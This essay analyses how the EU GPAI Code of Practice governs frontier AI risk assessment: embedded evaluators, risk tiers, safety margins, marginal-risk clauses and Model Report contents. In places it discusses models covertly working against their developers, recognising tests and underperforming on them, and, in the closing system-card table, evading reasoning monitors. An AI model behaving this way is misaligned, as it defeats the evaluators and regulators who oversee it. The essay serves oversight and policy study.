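In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit embedded evaluators. The AI Office followed on 27 November with a call for experts to join an online workshop in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* raises questions that the pilots left open:

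- whether embedded evaluators need extra qualifications, and whether a regulator should grade them
- which internal models, training data, logs and incident records they should see, and for how long
- what they may publish, and on what grounds a provider may redact or delay it
- whether evaluators should rotate, or wait before working elsewhere

The call cites three proposals. The most detailed, a GovAI paper by Charnock and colleagues, recommends continuous assessment of how the company monitors its internal agents, what restrictions it places on them, and whether its models behave as intended. Evaluators would see what employees doing similar work see, and the company would have to give reasons for refusing any request. The evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The company could redact sensitive information, but the evaluators would say whether a redaction affected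 their conclusions.

The AI Evaluator Forum sets minimum conditions and leaves the design open. Besides independence, it asks for several evaluators with different expertise, openness about methods and terms, protection from retaliation, and access equal to that of highly privileged employees. Two vice-chairs in the drafting of the Code, Markus Anderljung and Anka Reuel, co-wrote the GovAI paper, and Anderljung also signed the letter.

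Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) deals with a narrower danger, models that covertly work against their developers. It proposes that evaluators verify or falsify the developer's own safety claims. This approach comes closest to how the Code works, since a provider already has to justify its decision to the AI Office. However, evaluators who test only the developer's claims can miss risks that those claims don't cover.

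OpenAI has begun to try this approach. On 16 November 2026 it announced agreements with four research groups: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to test four claims, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions
- strong tests and attacks do not bring out such behaviour
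- models have not attempted it during internal use
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable

The blogger welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms give them less access than OpenAI's chief executive promised. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, makes the same complaint in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, and it chooses which staff Apollo may speak to. Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

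The publication rules limit OpenAI's control over what Apollo reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

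Control over publication was in dispute across the industry. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports. Anthropic replied that its previous evaluators control their own conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

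The Code does not settle whether a right of approval is compatible with independence. Its definition of independence protects an evaluator's freedom to reach conclusions, and a provider could argue that approval affects only what the public reads. But providers must attach outside evaluators' reports to the Model Report only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, so a sufficiently restrictive contract could also keep part of a report from the AI Office, at least until the Office asked for more.

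The Code requires state-of-the-art evaluations, though it does not explicitly require embedded evaluation. The January workshop is meant to discuss the state of the art. If the AI Office concludes that embedded evaluation is now the state of the art for loss of control, a signatory that gives outside evaluators only an external interface will find it harder to argue that their access is adequate.

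### The dispute over compulsory outside testing

Industry critics object that Appendix 3.5 goes further than the Act. Recital 114 says that providers should test their models, "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing", which seems to leave the choice to them. Industry documents use similar language. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, describes outside assessment as a complement to internal testing "where appropriate". Charnock and colleagues found comparable qualifications in the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all from companies that signed the Code.

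Supporters of the duty can answer that a recital helps to interpret the law but creates no obligation or right by itself, and that "as appropriate" lets the Code specify when outside testing is appropriate. The European Commission relies on Article 55(1)(b), the general duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, and calls external evaluators a key element of it. Companies can also decline to sign the Code.

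Read on its own, the recital better supports the critics' interpretation. That interpretation would be a good defence for a company that had tested its model rigorously in-house but not signed the Code. It would help a signatory much less, because a signatory has chosen to rely on a code that requires more. Companies are not entirely free in that choice, however, since those that don't sign can expect closer scrutiny.

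The critics also argue there are too few qualified evaluators. The shortage is real, but the exception for failed searches already allows for it, and steady demand for outside tests would give evaluators a reason to hire and train people. Other lawmakers have accepted the same burden. Charnock and colleagues point to Illinois' SB 315, which requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its rules.

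The main argument for the duty is that a provider has a commercial interest in a reassuring result. Outsiders can also contribute knowledge that the provider lacks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that publishing more information would not achieve the same thing, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. But it also finds that even the best current outside assessments lack features standard in more established industries.

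Independence does not make a test more realistic, either. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the test setting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider's team and an outside team would each overlook a dangerous ability 30% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both overlook it only 9% of the time. If they usually overlook it because the model recognises tests and underperforms, they will tend to fail together, and the figure stays close to 30%. An outside team therefore adds most when it uses different methods and has enough access to find out why the model scored as it did.

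## Justifying that the risk is acceptable

After testing a model, the provider must decide how much risk is too much and whether the model stays below that level. Under Commitment 4 of the Code, the provider chooses the level but must justify both that choice and its conclusion that the model stays below it.

### Setting the tiers

For each systemic risk it has identified, a signatory must define risk tiers in its Framework. Under Measure 4.1, the tiers must be measurable, be based mainly on what the model can do, and include at least one that the model has not yet reached.

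A model that reaches a tier may still pose an acceptable risk. The Framework must outline the mitigations the provider would need at each tier, so a model that reaches a tier usually needs stronger mitigations. If the model had already reached every tier, the provider could not use the tiers to detect further growth in capability.

A model can reach a framework's highest risk tier within months of the framework's publication. In May 2026, OpenAI published a summary of its EU Framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), with three tiers for cyber offence. One way for a model to reach the highest tier is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model had met the "Critical" cyber threshold in a separate company policy. That threshold describes almost the same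 ability. If Astra is also in the third tier, OpenAI needs a fourth, which the full version of the Framework that goes to the AI Office may already have.

A signatory may replace tiers with other criteria only if tiers do not suit the risk and the risk is not one of the Code's four specified risks. Harmful manipulation is one of the four, but OpenAI's public summary defines no tiers for it and describes the company's approach as exploratory. OpenAI believes monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing before release. That view is scientifically reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with Measure 4.1 unless the full Framework contains tiers for manipulation.

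The signatory must also decide whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable, and the Code does not explain how to combine the separate risks. Suppose a signatory accepts a 1% yearly chance of serious harm from each of four independent risks. The chance of at least one harm is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9% a year. If the signatory would have rejected a single risk of 3.9%, it needs to explain why it accepts four risks with the same combined probability.

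Finally, the signatory must justify how its use of the tiers ensures that the risks are acceptable. The provider of the invented Model X could connect its 20% tier to harm, since saying only that 20% seemed cautious would not be enough. It might estimate that at a 20% completion rate, the share of criminal groups' attacks that succeed would rise from 2% to 5%. If 50 groups each made ten attempts a year and each success caused €200,000 of damage, yearly damage would rise from €2 million to €5 million. The AI Office could then challenge the estimated link between completion rate and successful attacks, the assumption that the number of attacks stays the same, or the view that an extra €3 million a year is tolerable.

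Few companies can say with much confidence how a model's capabilities relate to acceptable risk. In its November 2025 update on risk management, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found no clear methods for defining acceptable risk or linking capabilities to it.

### Two companies' thresholds for the same risk

OpenAI and Anthropic both have public thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's come from its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*, the company has a separate document for regulatory purposes, the Frontier Compliance Framework, with its own tiers.

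| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | Meaningful help for people with a basic technical background in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Significant help for people with a basic technical background in making or obtaining such weapons, and in using them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
| Compared with | Tools available in 2021 | No stated baseline |
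| Upper threshold | Enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or new biological threat without human help | Replacing the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop and use a new weapon as harmful as COVID-19 |
| Compared with | No stated baseline | The best AI models of 2023 |

OpenAI also has a tier below these, for models that offer little more than a search engine or give experts minor help.

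OpenAI's and Anthropic's lower thresholds are similar, but a model that helped a novice make a pathogen without helping to spread it could reach only OpenAI's. The upper thresholds differ more. A model that could produce a known, regulated pathogen by itself would be in OpenAI's highest tier but might not meet Anthropic's upper threshold, which covers only new weapons.

Neither company publishes a number for "meaningful" or "significant" help. In the 2025 laboratory trial with novices, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, and it is unclear whether a firm result of that size would count as either. OpenAI sets some test scores in advance as signs that a model may have reached a threshold, but it makes the final decision through a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that companies' safety frameworks typically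 lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

### Should providers set their own thresholds?

One objection is that a company with a product to sell decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. It can set a limit that its model will meet, and two companies can accept different levels of the same risk to the public.

The Code's timing rules do not fully prevent this. A provider must confirm its first Framework at least two weeks before it places the model on the market, and by then it may have seen most of the test results. It can also update the Framework later, and the Code does not expressly forbid raising a tier after a bad score. But every update needs a dated changelog that gives the reasons, so the AI Office would see the change.

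A company may also have good reasons to revise its rules under pressure. OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026, after Astra came close to the policy's "Critical" threshold, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The timing looks bad, but OpenAI was also adding monitoring that requires about 20% extra computation, which a company that only wanted looser rules would be unlikely to do.

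The case for letting providers choose is mainly practical. What a 20% tier means depends on the exercises used to measure it, so a common number would require a common test. Developers would soon learn to do well on such a test, and it would become too easy as models improved. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Even Martino Lena, who criticises the providers' discretion, thinks it is too optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards in such a fast-moving field.

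Martino Lena instead proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which providers make value judgements, so that it can compare their choices. One such judgement is how to score a refusal in a test of dangerous capabilities. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counted refusals as successes, preferring to overstate the model's abilities rather than understate them. Another company could make the opposite choice and report a much lower score for a similar model.

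These are good reasons not to impose one number on everyone, but they are much weaker support for letting a provider decide how much harm the public should tolerate, since a company has no special expertise in that. The AI Office can contest the provider's decision because providers must justify their tiers, but only if it treats "we consider this acceptable" as a claim that needs support.

### The safety margin

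When it compares its results with its tiers, a signatory must add a safety margin. Samwald and colleagues list three sources of error and change that the margin must take into account:

- the source of the risk, for example because the model becomes more capable after the assessment
- the assessment, for example because testers failed to draw out the model's full ability, or because similar assessments have been wrong before
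- the mitigations, for example because attackers get around them or switch them off

The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk", but the Code sets no minimum size and no formula.

Anthropic's testing method once included a numerical margin, a sixfold buffer. In October 2024, the company replaced it with a more general requirement to estimate informally how further research and scaling would affect the model's results. The company explained in its policy's changelog that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer needed.

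OpenAI treats the capabilities its testers elicit from a model in a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had.

For example, on 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, after more tests, it announced that Astra did meet the threshold. A company that had waited for proof would have lost more than three weeks of preparation. The rule is easy to apply and errs on the side of caution, but its result still depends on how hard the company tries to rule the capability out.

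### Model X: 17% or 21.4%?

The provider of the invented Model X has run its larger suite of 240 exercises. The model completed 24 of them, or 10%, and the upper end of the 95% interval is 14.4%. The provider adds 3 percentage points because its testers may have missed useful techniques, and 4 because better tools will appear after release. It can combine these figures in several ways:

| Method | Calculation | Result | Against the 20% tier |
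|---|---|---|---|
| Start from the score | 10 + 3 + 4 | 17% | Below |
| Start from the upper limit | 14.4 + 3 + 4 | 21.4% | Above |
| Treat 3 and 4 as worst cases and combine the errors | 13.5 + √(4.4² + 1.5² + 2²) | About 18.6% | Below |

The Code does not specify which method to use. The 17% figure does not account for chance in the choice of exercises. This omission is hard to defend because the Code requires the margin to cover uncertainty in the assessment.

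The 21.4% figure is conservative if 3 and 4 are the largest errors the provider can imagine, because it then assumes that every error is at its worst at the same time. The third method instead takes half of each allowance as the likely error, which gives a central estimate of 10 + 1.5 + 2, or 13.5%. It then combines the remaining uncertainties by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, a standard rule for independent errors.

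But if 3 and 4 are the provider's best guesses, 17% is its central estimate and 21.4% is a reasonable upper limit. That limit may be too low, since the guesses could also be wrong. The same two numbers therefore support opposite decisions, depending on what the provider meant by them.

A reviewer should ask:

- Did the provider choose its method before it saw the score?
- Are the 3 and 4 points best guesses or worst cases, and what data support them? If the company's last model gained nine points in the six months after release, 4 is too small.
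- Are the errors independent? A new agent framework could reveal weak elicitation and also count as a later tool, so the two allowances may overlap or rise together.
- Are the 240 exercises independent? If they are 60 exercises in four variants each, the upper limit could be 17.6%, and even the third method would give about 21.5%.
- Does the margin allow for an attacker who does one step by hand? The tier counts only what the model completes unaided.

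With results this close, the provider cannot rule out that Model X has reached the tier, so it should treat the tier as reached, as OpenAI did with Astra. The provider then has to define a higher tier, because Measure 4.1 requires one that the model has not reached. Its case for release now depends on the mitigations.

The case for accepting this risk is weak. The provider estimated that its mitigations would stop nine in ten criminal groups, leaving €1.4 million of the €14 million increase in yearly damage. If they stop only eight in ten, the remaining increase doubles to €2.8 million, so the safety margin also has to cover errors in the nine-in-ten estimate. The main evidence for that estimate is 40 failed attempts to bypass the safeguards, which is consistent with an attacker having a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

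The provider should therefore not release the invented Model X to the general public yet. The provider could instead give access to vetted users while experienced testers spend the proposed 400 hours attacking the safeguards. That restricted release needs its own justification, but the provider can check who the users are and close an account quickly. If the testers find no reliable bypass in that time, the provider will have a much better argument for a wider release.

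### Proceeding, and explaining why

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. A provider that finds an unacceptable risk during training therefore cannot wait until release to address it.

If the risks are unacceptable, or the provider can foresee that they soon will be, the provider must fix the problem before going ahead. It can keep the model off the market, restrict access, or withdraw or recall a model that is already out. It must also add mitigations and then repeat the identification, analysis and acceptance steps. If the provider of Model X expects better tools to push the model's score past the tier within weeks, it cannot rely on the score being below the tier today.

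Under Measure 7.2, the Model Report must give a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. A safety case would suit this, though the Code does not require one. The report must also describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

For a restricted release of the invented Model X, the provider could list these conditions:

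- a publicly available tool raises the model's score on the same exercises by more than 4 points
- anyone finds a way around the safeguards that works on more than half of the 50 intrusion requests
- a group without experts uses the model to complete a real intrusion
- someone outside the vetted group gets regular access

The provider or the AI Office could observe each of them. "The risk landscape changes materially" would be much less useful, because the provider could always argue that the change was not material enough.

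The provider must also describe how it made the decision, including whether and how outside evaluators influenced it and whether other outsiders, such as governments, had input. The Framework has to explain in advance any process for such outside input. A useful description would cover what the evaluators recommended and, if the provider disagreed, why. If an outside team had advised against releasing Model X and the report mentioned only that the provider had "consulted" it, the AI Office would not learn of that advice from the report.

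### Comparing the model with an earlier one

A provider can avoid part of this work by arguing that its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model, based on its risk scenarios, benchmark scores and other known differences.

Unless the reference model was on the market before the Code's publication, it must also have gone through the full assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office must have received its Model Report. The provider must know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes the provider has this knowledge of its own models, but the requirement makes a comparison with a competitor's closed model difficult.

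A successful comparison removes several duties:

| Duty | When the exemption applies |
|---|---|
| Testing by outside evaluators before release | For the risk in question |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | For the risk in question |
| Updating the Model Report every six months | If the model qualifies for every identified risk |
| Publishing a summary of the Model Report, where this would otherwise be necessary | If the model is similarly safe or safer |
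| Publishing a summary of the Framework, where this would otherwise be necessary | If all the provider's models qualify |

The provider must still assess the model itself and report to the AI Office. If the reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

Comparing a new model with a reference model makes sense for small updates, since repeating every outside test for a slightly faster version would waste the time of scarce evaluators. But small increases in capability can add up. If Model X, which completed 10% of the exercises, became an accepted reference model, and each successor completed one percentage point more than the model before it, no single step would look material, but the tenth successor would complete 20%. The Code does not clearly prevent a provider from using each model as the reference for the next one.

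Measurement error can hide larger increases between releases. If two models each have a true success rate of 10% and each attempts its own sample of 240 exercises, their scores can easily differ by about 5 points by chance. A provider that dismissed every difference of that size as noise could let the true rate rise from 10% to 20% in two releases. Reducing the chance difference to one point would take about 6,900 exercises per model, though fewer if both models attempted the same ones.

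The Code partly protects against this. The margin of error must be "negligible", and signatories must add a safety margin wide enough to account for measurement errors and gaps in their knowledge of the reference model. The tiers also still apply. But the duties that the comparison removes include the outside tests most likely to catch gradual growth. A simple remedy would be to compare every new model with the last one that outside evaluators tested, instead of its immediate predecessor.

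### When competitors are less careful

A marginal-risk clause lets a provider relax its own rules if a competitor has released a dangerous model, on the theory that holding back would no longer prevent much harm.

Anthropic's current policy, for example, has special rules for when the company judges AI risk across the industry to be high and is "justifying our decision to move forward based partly on a marginal risk analysis". The policy defines such an analysis as an argument that the risks from Anthropic's own systems are "relatively lower" given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose.

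Anthropic must then compare its abilities and safeguards with those of competitors and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also describe the benefits it expects from continuing and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

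Anthropic explains the clause as a response to a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to making its own models' risks acceptable whatever its competitors did. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears has not yet arisen.

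GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it would not follow in practice. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a similar clause. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects that this makes the amount of risk OpenAI tolerates depend on other companies, when OpenAI should set that amount in advance. OpenAI's public summary for the EU does not include the clause.

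The trouble with the argument is that every provider can use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that seven similar models each add €2 million to yearly cybercrime damage, raising it from €2 million to €16 million. Each provider can truthfully say that damage would still be €14 million if it withdrew its model. All seven models stay on the market, and by this argument no provider is responsible for the combined €14 million increase.

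A provider can legitimately consider competitors' models in a risk assessment, because it may need to know what attackers can already do with them to estimate how much its own model would add. A marginal-risk clause goes further by changing how much risk the provider will accept.

Maiziere (2026), in *Dispatch from Brussels*, advises companies to read the AI Office's July 2026 position on these clauses carefully. The position limits the clauses to exceptional circumstances, with safeguards on evidence and procedure, so they allow much less than some descriptions suggest.

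The AI Office's position is still more lenient than the Code's text. Measure 4.2 allows a provider to proceed only if its model's risks are acceptable, and it makes no exception for competitors' behaviour. A provider that invokes a marginal-risk clause should at least have to show that the competing model is available and dangerous and that releasing its own model would add little harm. It should also have to show when its normal rules will apply again. Anthropic's approval procedure would probably meet part of the procedural requirement, but Anthropic would need stronger evidence for its description of competitors than a company's impression of a rival's safeguards.

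### Forecasting the next tier

For every risk that has tiers, the provider must estimate in its Framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the provider must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. The provider must also use its best efforts to collect relevant information through monitoring after release. METR (2025) drafted a sample Framework, mainly from the Code, with a separate section for the timeline estimates.

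A forecast gives the provider time to prepare. If safeguards for the next tier take nine months to build and the provider estimates a 30% chance of reaching that tier within six months, it should already be working on them. The AI Office can also compare old forecasts with what happened to help judge how large the provider's safety margins should be.

Capabilities can advance faster than such a forecast predicts. OpenAI's public summary contains no dates, but the company published it ten weeks before concluding that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. A May forecast that the next cyber tier was at least six months away would have looked wrong by August.

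The Code allows providers to use surveys, combined forecasts and estimates they produce together. In March 2026, the signatories' taskforce considered a proposal for joint forecasting. Combining forecasts helps most when forecasters make different mistakes. If five companies' forecasts are each typically wrong by six months and their errors are independent, the average is typically wrong by about 2.7 months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because all five rely on the same trends, the figure is about 4.6 months.

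A joint forecast can't replace a company's own, because the date a model reaches a risk threshold also depends on the company's confidential plans for training and release. A useful joint forecast would also need at least one shared definition or test, because OpenAI and Anthropic could both predict when a model will reach the upper threshold for biological weapons and mean different events.

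## Writing the Model Report and keeping it up to date

A provider that has decided to release a model uses the Model Report to give the AI Office its reasons and evidence. The evidence comes from test logs, risk estimates, evaluators' reports and the minutes of the meeting that approved the launch. Under Commitment 7, the provider may refer to documents it has already sent, and a small or medium-sized company may give less detail.

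A provider may also cover several models in one report if its assessment of one cannot be understood without the others. OpenAI's public *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) covers three models that differ in capability and cost. OpenAI treated all three as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and adapted the safeguards to each. One Model Report could cover such a family, as long as the AI Office can tell which results and safeguards belong to which model.

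### The contents, item by item

The AI Office sees every item in this table, and the last column lists anyone else who may see it. Under Measure 7.2, the report also contains the provider's justification for accepting the risk.

| Item | Evidence behind it | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Model description (7.1) | Architecture, training method and data, capabilities and tendencies, differences from the provider's other models | AI Office |
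| Use (7.1) | Past and expected uses, including use in building, overseeing or testing other models | AI Office |
| Versions (7.1) | Each version on the market or in use, with its risks and mitigations | AI Office |
| Model specification (7.1) | Principles, their order of priority, topics to refuse, system prompt | AI Office; the public, if the provider links to a published text |
| Risk identification and modelling (7.3) | The search for risks, assumptions about use, results of the modelling | AI Office; in outline, readers of any public summary |
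| Risk estimates (7.3) | Estimates with reasons; risk with mitigations compared with the fully elicited model | AI Office; in outline, readers of any public summary |
| Evaluation results (7.3) | All relevant results; tasks, method, scoring and elicitation; comparisons with people, other versions and other settings | AI Office; in outline, readers of any public summary |
| Samples (7.3) | At least five random samples of inputs and outputs per relevant evaluation, plus any transcripts that matter to a risk | AI Office, which can ask for more |
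| Testers' access and resources (7.3) | What inside and outside teams received | AI Office; outside evaluators may report their part directly |
| "Similarly safe or safer" (7.3), if claimed | Proof that both models meet the criteria | AI Office |
| Safety mitigations (7.3) | Every measure, how it meets the Code, its limitations | AI Office; in outline, readers of any public summary |
| Security mitigations (7.3) | Security Goal, measures, fit with outside standards, reasons for any substitute | AI Office; in outline, readers of any public summary |
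| The next six months (7.3) | Planned techniques, expected changes in the model, new mitigations | AI Office |
| Outside reports (7.4) | Reports by evaluators and security reviewers; reasons for choosing the evaluators, or for having none | AI Office, as far as confidentiality duties allow; the public, if the evaluators publish |
| Wider changes (7.5) | Discoveries that alter the risks for the whole field | AI Office |

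The entry on evaluation results requires providers to report all relevant results. Suppose a provider runs a cyber test with three agent frameworks, and the model scores 8%, 11% and 19%. The AI Office most needs the 19% result, and a report that gave only the 8% would breach Measure 7.3 even if that figure were accurate. Because the provider is the first to judge which results are relevant, a reviewer should ask how many times the team ran each test and what happened in any runs the report leaves out.

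The comparisons required for each score also help a reviewer interpret it. A score of 40% on a set of laboratory questions could be alarming if experts score 35%, but much less so if first-year students score 60%. The Code requires a human baseline only where one is applicable, but a provider that omits the baseline for a test people could easily take should explain why.

Measure 7.5 covers information beyond the model itself. Samwald and colleagues' examples include new architectures that use computing power much more efficiently and techniques that make it easier to train a model across many separate sites. They also include model reasoning that is harder for people to read, which would weaken a mitigation that many companies use. These are some of a developer's most valuable secrets, and signatories share them on the understanding that the AI Office will treat them as confidential under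 Article 78 of the Act and treat plans for future models as subject to change.

### How the model should behave

A reviewer can't tell whether a model misbehaved in a test without knowing what its provider wanted it to do. Measure 7.1 therefore requires a model specification, which sets out the principles the model should follow, how it should weigh principles and instructions against each other, which topics it should refuse, and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user writes anything).

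The Code leaves open how detailed the principles in a model specification must be. It also refers to "the system prompt", although one model may run with different prompts in a chat website, a phone app and a coding tool. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* argues that the specification should be detailed enough to serve its purpose, which is to help the AI Office assess whether mitigations are appropriate. A provider would therefore have to include any behaviour that significantly affects systemic risk, such as limits on how far the model may act on its own. A rule against helping with bombs should state whether the model may still give general information about them. If the model should be honest but also withhold dangerous information, the specification should state which principle takes priority.

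By the same reasoning, the provider would have to supply the system prompts for all of its own AI systems that use the model. Signatories have agreed to interpret the Code in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risks, and a prompt that gives a coding agent wide permissions may affect those risks more than anything in the chat website's prompt. I expect the AI Office to favour this broader reading, although the singular "the system prompt" fits it poorly. GovAI presents the paper as its author's view, not as legal advice.

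### Why the samples must be random

A transcript usually shows why the model failed, which a low score doesn't. A provider that picked its own examples could choose five in which the model failed the task itself, even if many other runs in the test crashed, so Measure 7.3 requires randomly chosen examples.

Five sample transcripts are enough to expose only common faults. If a fault occurs in a share *f* of runs, the chance that at least one of five random transcripts shows it is 1 − (1 − *f*)⁵. That chance is about 83% for a fault in 30% of runs, but only 41% for a fault in 10%. Five clean transcripts are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a fault in up to 45% of runs. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one run in ten, a reviewer needs 29 transcripts.

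The samples become more informative when a reviewer reads them together. If a provider runs 20 relevant evaluations on the same software, the report contains at least 100 transcripts. A fault in that software that spoils 5% of runs would then have a more than 99% chance of appearing in at least one of them.

The AI Office can also ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further random samples. It would be better for the Office to choose the run numbers itself, because a provider could draw several random sets and submit only the best, which would not be a random sample. If 10% of runs had a fault, a provider that drew three sets of five would have a 93% chance of getting at least one set with no fault.

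### Delivering the report

Measure 7.7 requires providers to give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time they place the model on the market. Providers may redact only what national security laws require them to withhold. A company that uses classified material to test its model for nuclear risks might therefore have to leave out some of its most important results.

The provider may deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The provider must then send an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for proceeding and the wider changes under Measure 7.5. For a model released on Monday 2 November 2026, the full report would be due by 23 November if the provider used all 15 days.

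During those three weeks, the public could use the model while the AI Office had the provider's conclusion but not most of the evidence for it. The justification must be detailed, so it will probably include the main scores, but the interim report need not contain transcripts, scoring methods or outside reports. The Code does not require the provider to wait for the AI Office's approval in either case.

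### Who answers for the file

The Code does not name anyone who must sign the Model Report. A report counts as "confirmed" once it has the approvals that the company's own procedures require. Commitment 8 instead divides responsibility for systemic risk into four roles, which the provider must describe in its Framework. The Code presumes that a provider meets Measure 8.1 if it allocates them as follows, as appropriate for its risks:

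| Role | Who holds it | What a reviewer could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or another independent body | Did the board know about the weakest results? |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or products | Why did the company go ahead? |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products | Did the risk staff agree with the estimate? |
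| Assurance | For instance, a head of internal audit | Did the company follow its own Framework? |

The separation between the executives who own the risk and the one who monitors it matters most for the quality of the evidence. A head of product has good reasons to want to launch on time, so they should not decide alone whether a test was good enough. In a small or medium-sized company, one board member may take on the oversight role.

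Measure 8.2 requires adequate staff, money, information and computing power for these roles, and Measure 8.3 requires a healthy risk culture. One sign of such a culture is an anonymous survey in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. This matters for the report because the person most likely to know that a test is broken is often a junior engineer.

On 28 October 2026, the European Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal analysis of these duties. The analysis concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification. It interprets the measure by its wording, context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with priorities for implementation and a detailed checklist. A provider that departs from the standard allocation would be wise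 to use that checklist to explain its choice.

### The wider file and the public summary

Besides the Model Report, a provider must be able to produce the more detailed technical documentation covered by Measure 10.1. The provider must keep this documentation for the full ten years, even if it withdraws the model much earlier.

The provider must also keep track of the processes, measures and key decisions in its risk assessment. It need not store these records in one place, and may compile them when the AI Office asks. The ten-year rule appears before this requirement, and the Code gives no separate period for these records. Keeping them for ten years as well is safer, because a test result is hard to defend without a record of who decided to rely on it and why. The records are also much easier to write at the time. If a team changes how it scores refusals halfway through testing, it can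 write a dated note with the reason in a few minutes, but may be unable to reconstruct the decision three years later.

The public has much less access to the evidence. Under Measure 10.2, a signatory publishes summaries of its Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. It may remove anything that would weaken its mitigations or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary of a Model Report must still include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the mitigations.

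Publication can be necessary even though the AI Office already has the full report. Companies that build on the model can't compensate for a weak safeguard they don't know about, and outside researchers can't correct a poor test they haven't seen described. Publication is easiest to justify where outsiders could act on the information. The Code lets the provider make the first decision about whether to publish, as it does with whether test results are relevant.

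### Two public system cards

Most of what outsiders know about these assessments comes from system cards, the safety documents that companies publish with their models. In November 2026, Anthropic published a card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are one model with different safeguards, and OpenAI published one for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. The blogger thezvi quotes passages from Anthropic's card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and from OpenAI's in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Both commentaries focus on what is new and skip much of the routine material.

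| Item of Measure 7.3 | Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Risk level | Below the second biology threshold; "low" risk from misalignment | Critical for cyber; High for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement |
| Method and scoring | Graders scored reports that participants wrote with the model's help | Results relative to GPT-6 Astra; the quoted highlights give no sizes |
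| Human baseline | Estimates of how long the work would take without the model | None in thezvi's quotations |
| Comparison across versions | 15 working days of work saved or replaced, against 8.4 for Opus 5.5 | Similar on most alignment tests, but more signs of recognising tests |
| Limits of mitigations | Less predictable behaviour because the model often suspects a test | Weaker resistance to jailbreaks, which OpenAI partly repaired; better evasion of reasoning monitors in some tests |

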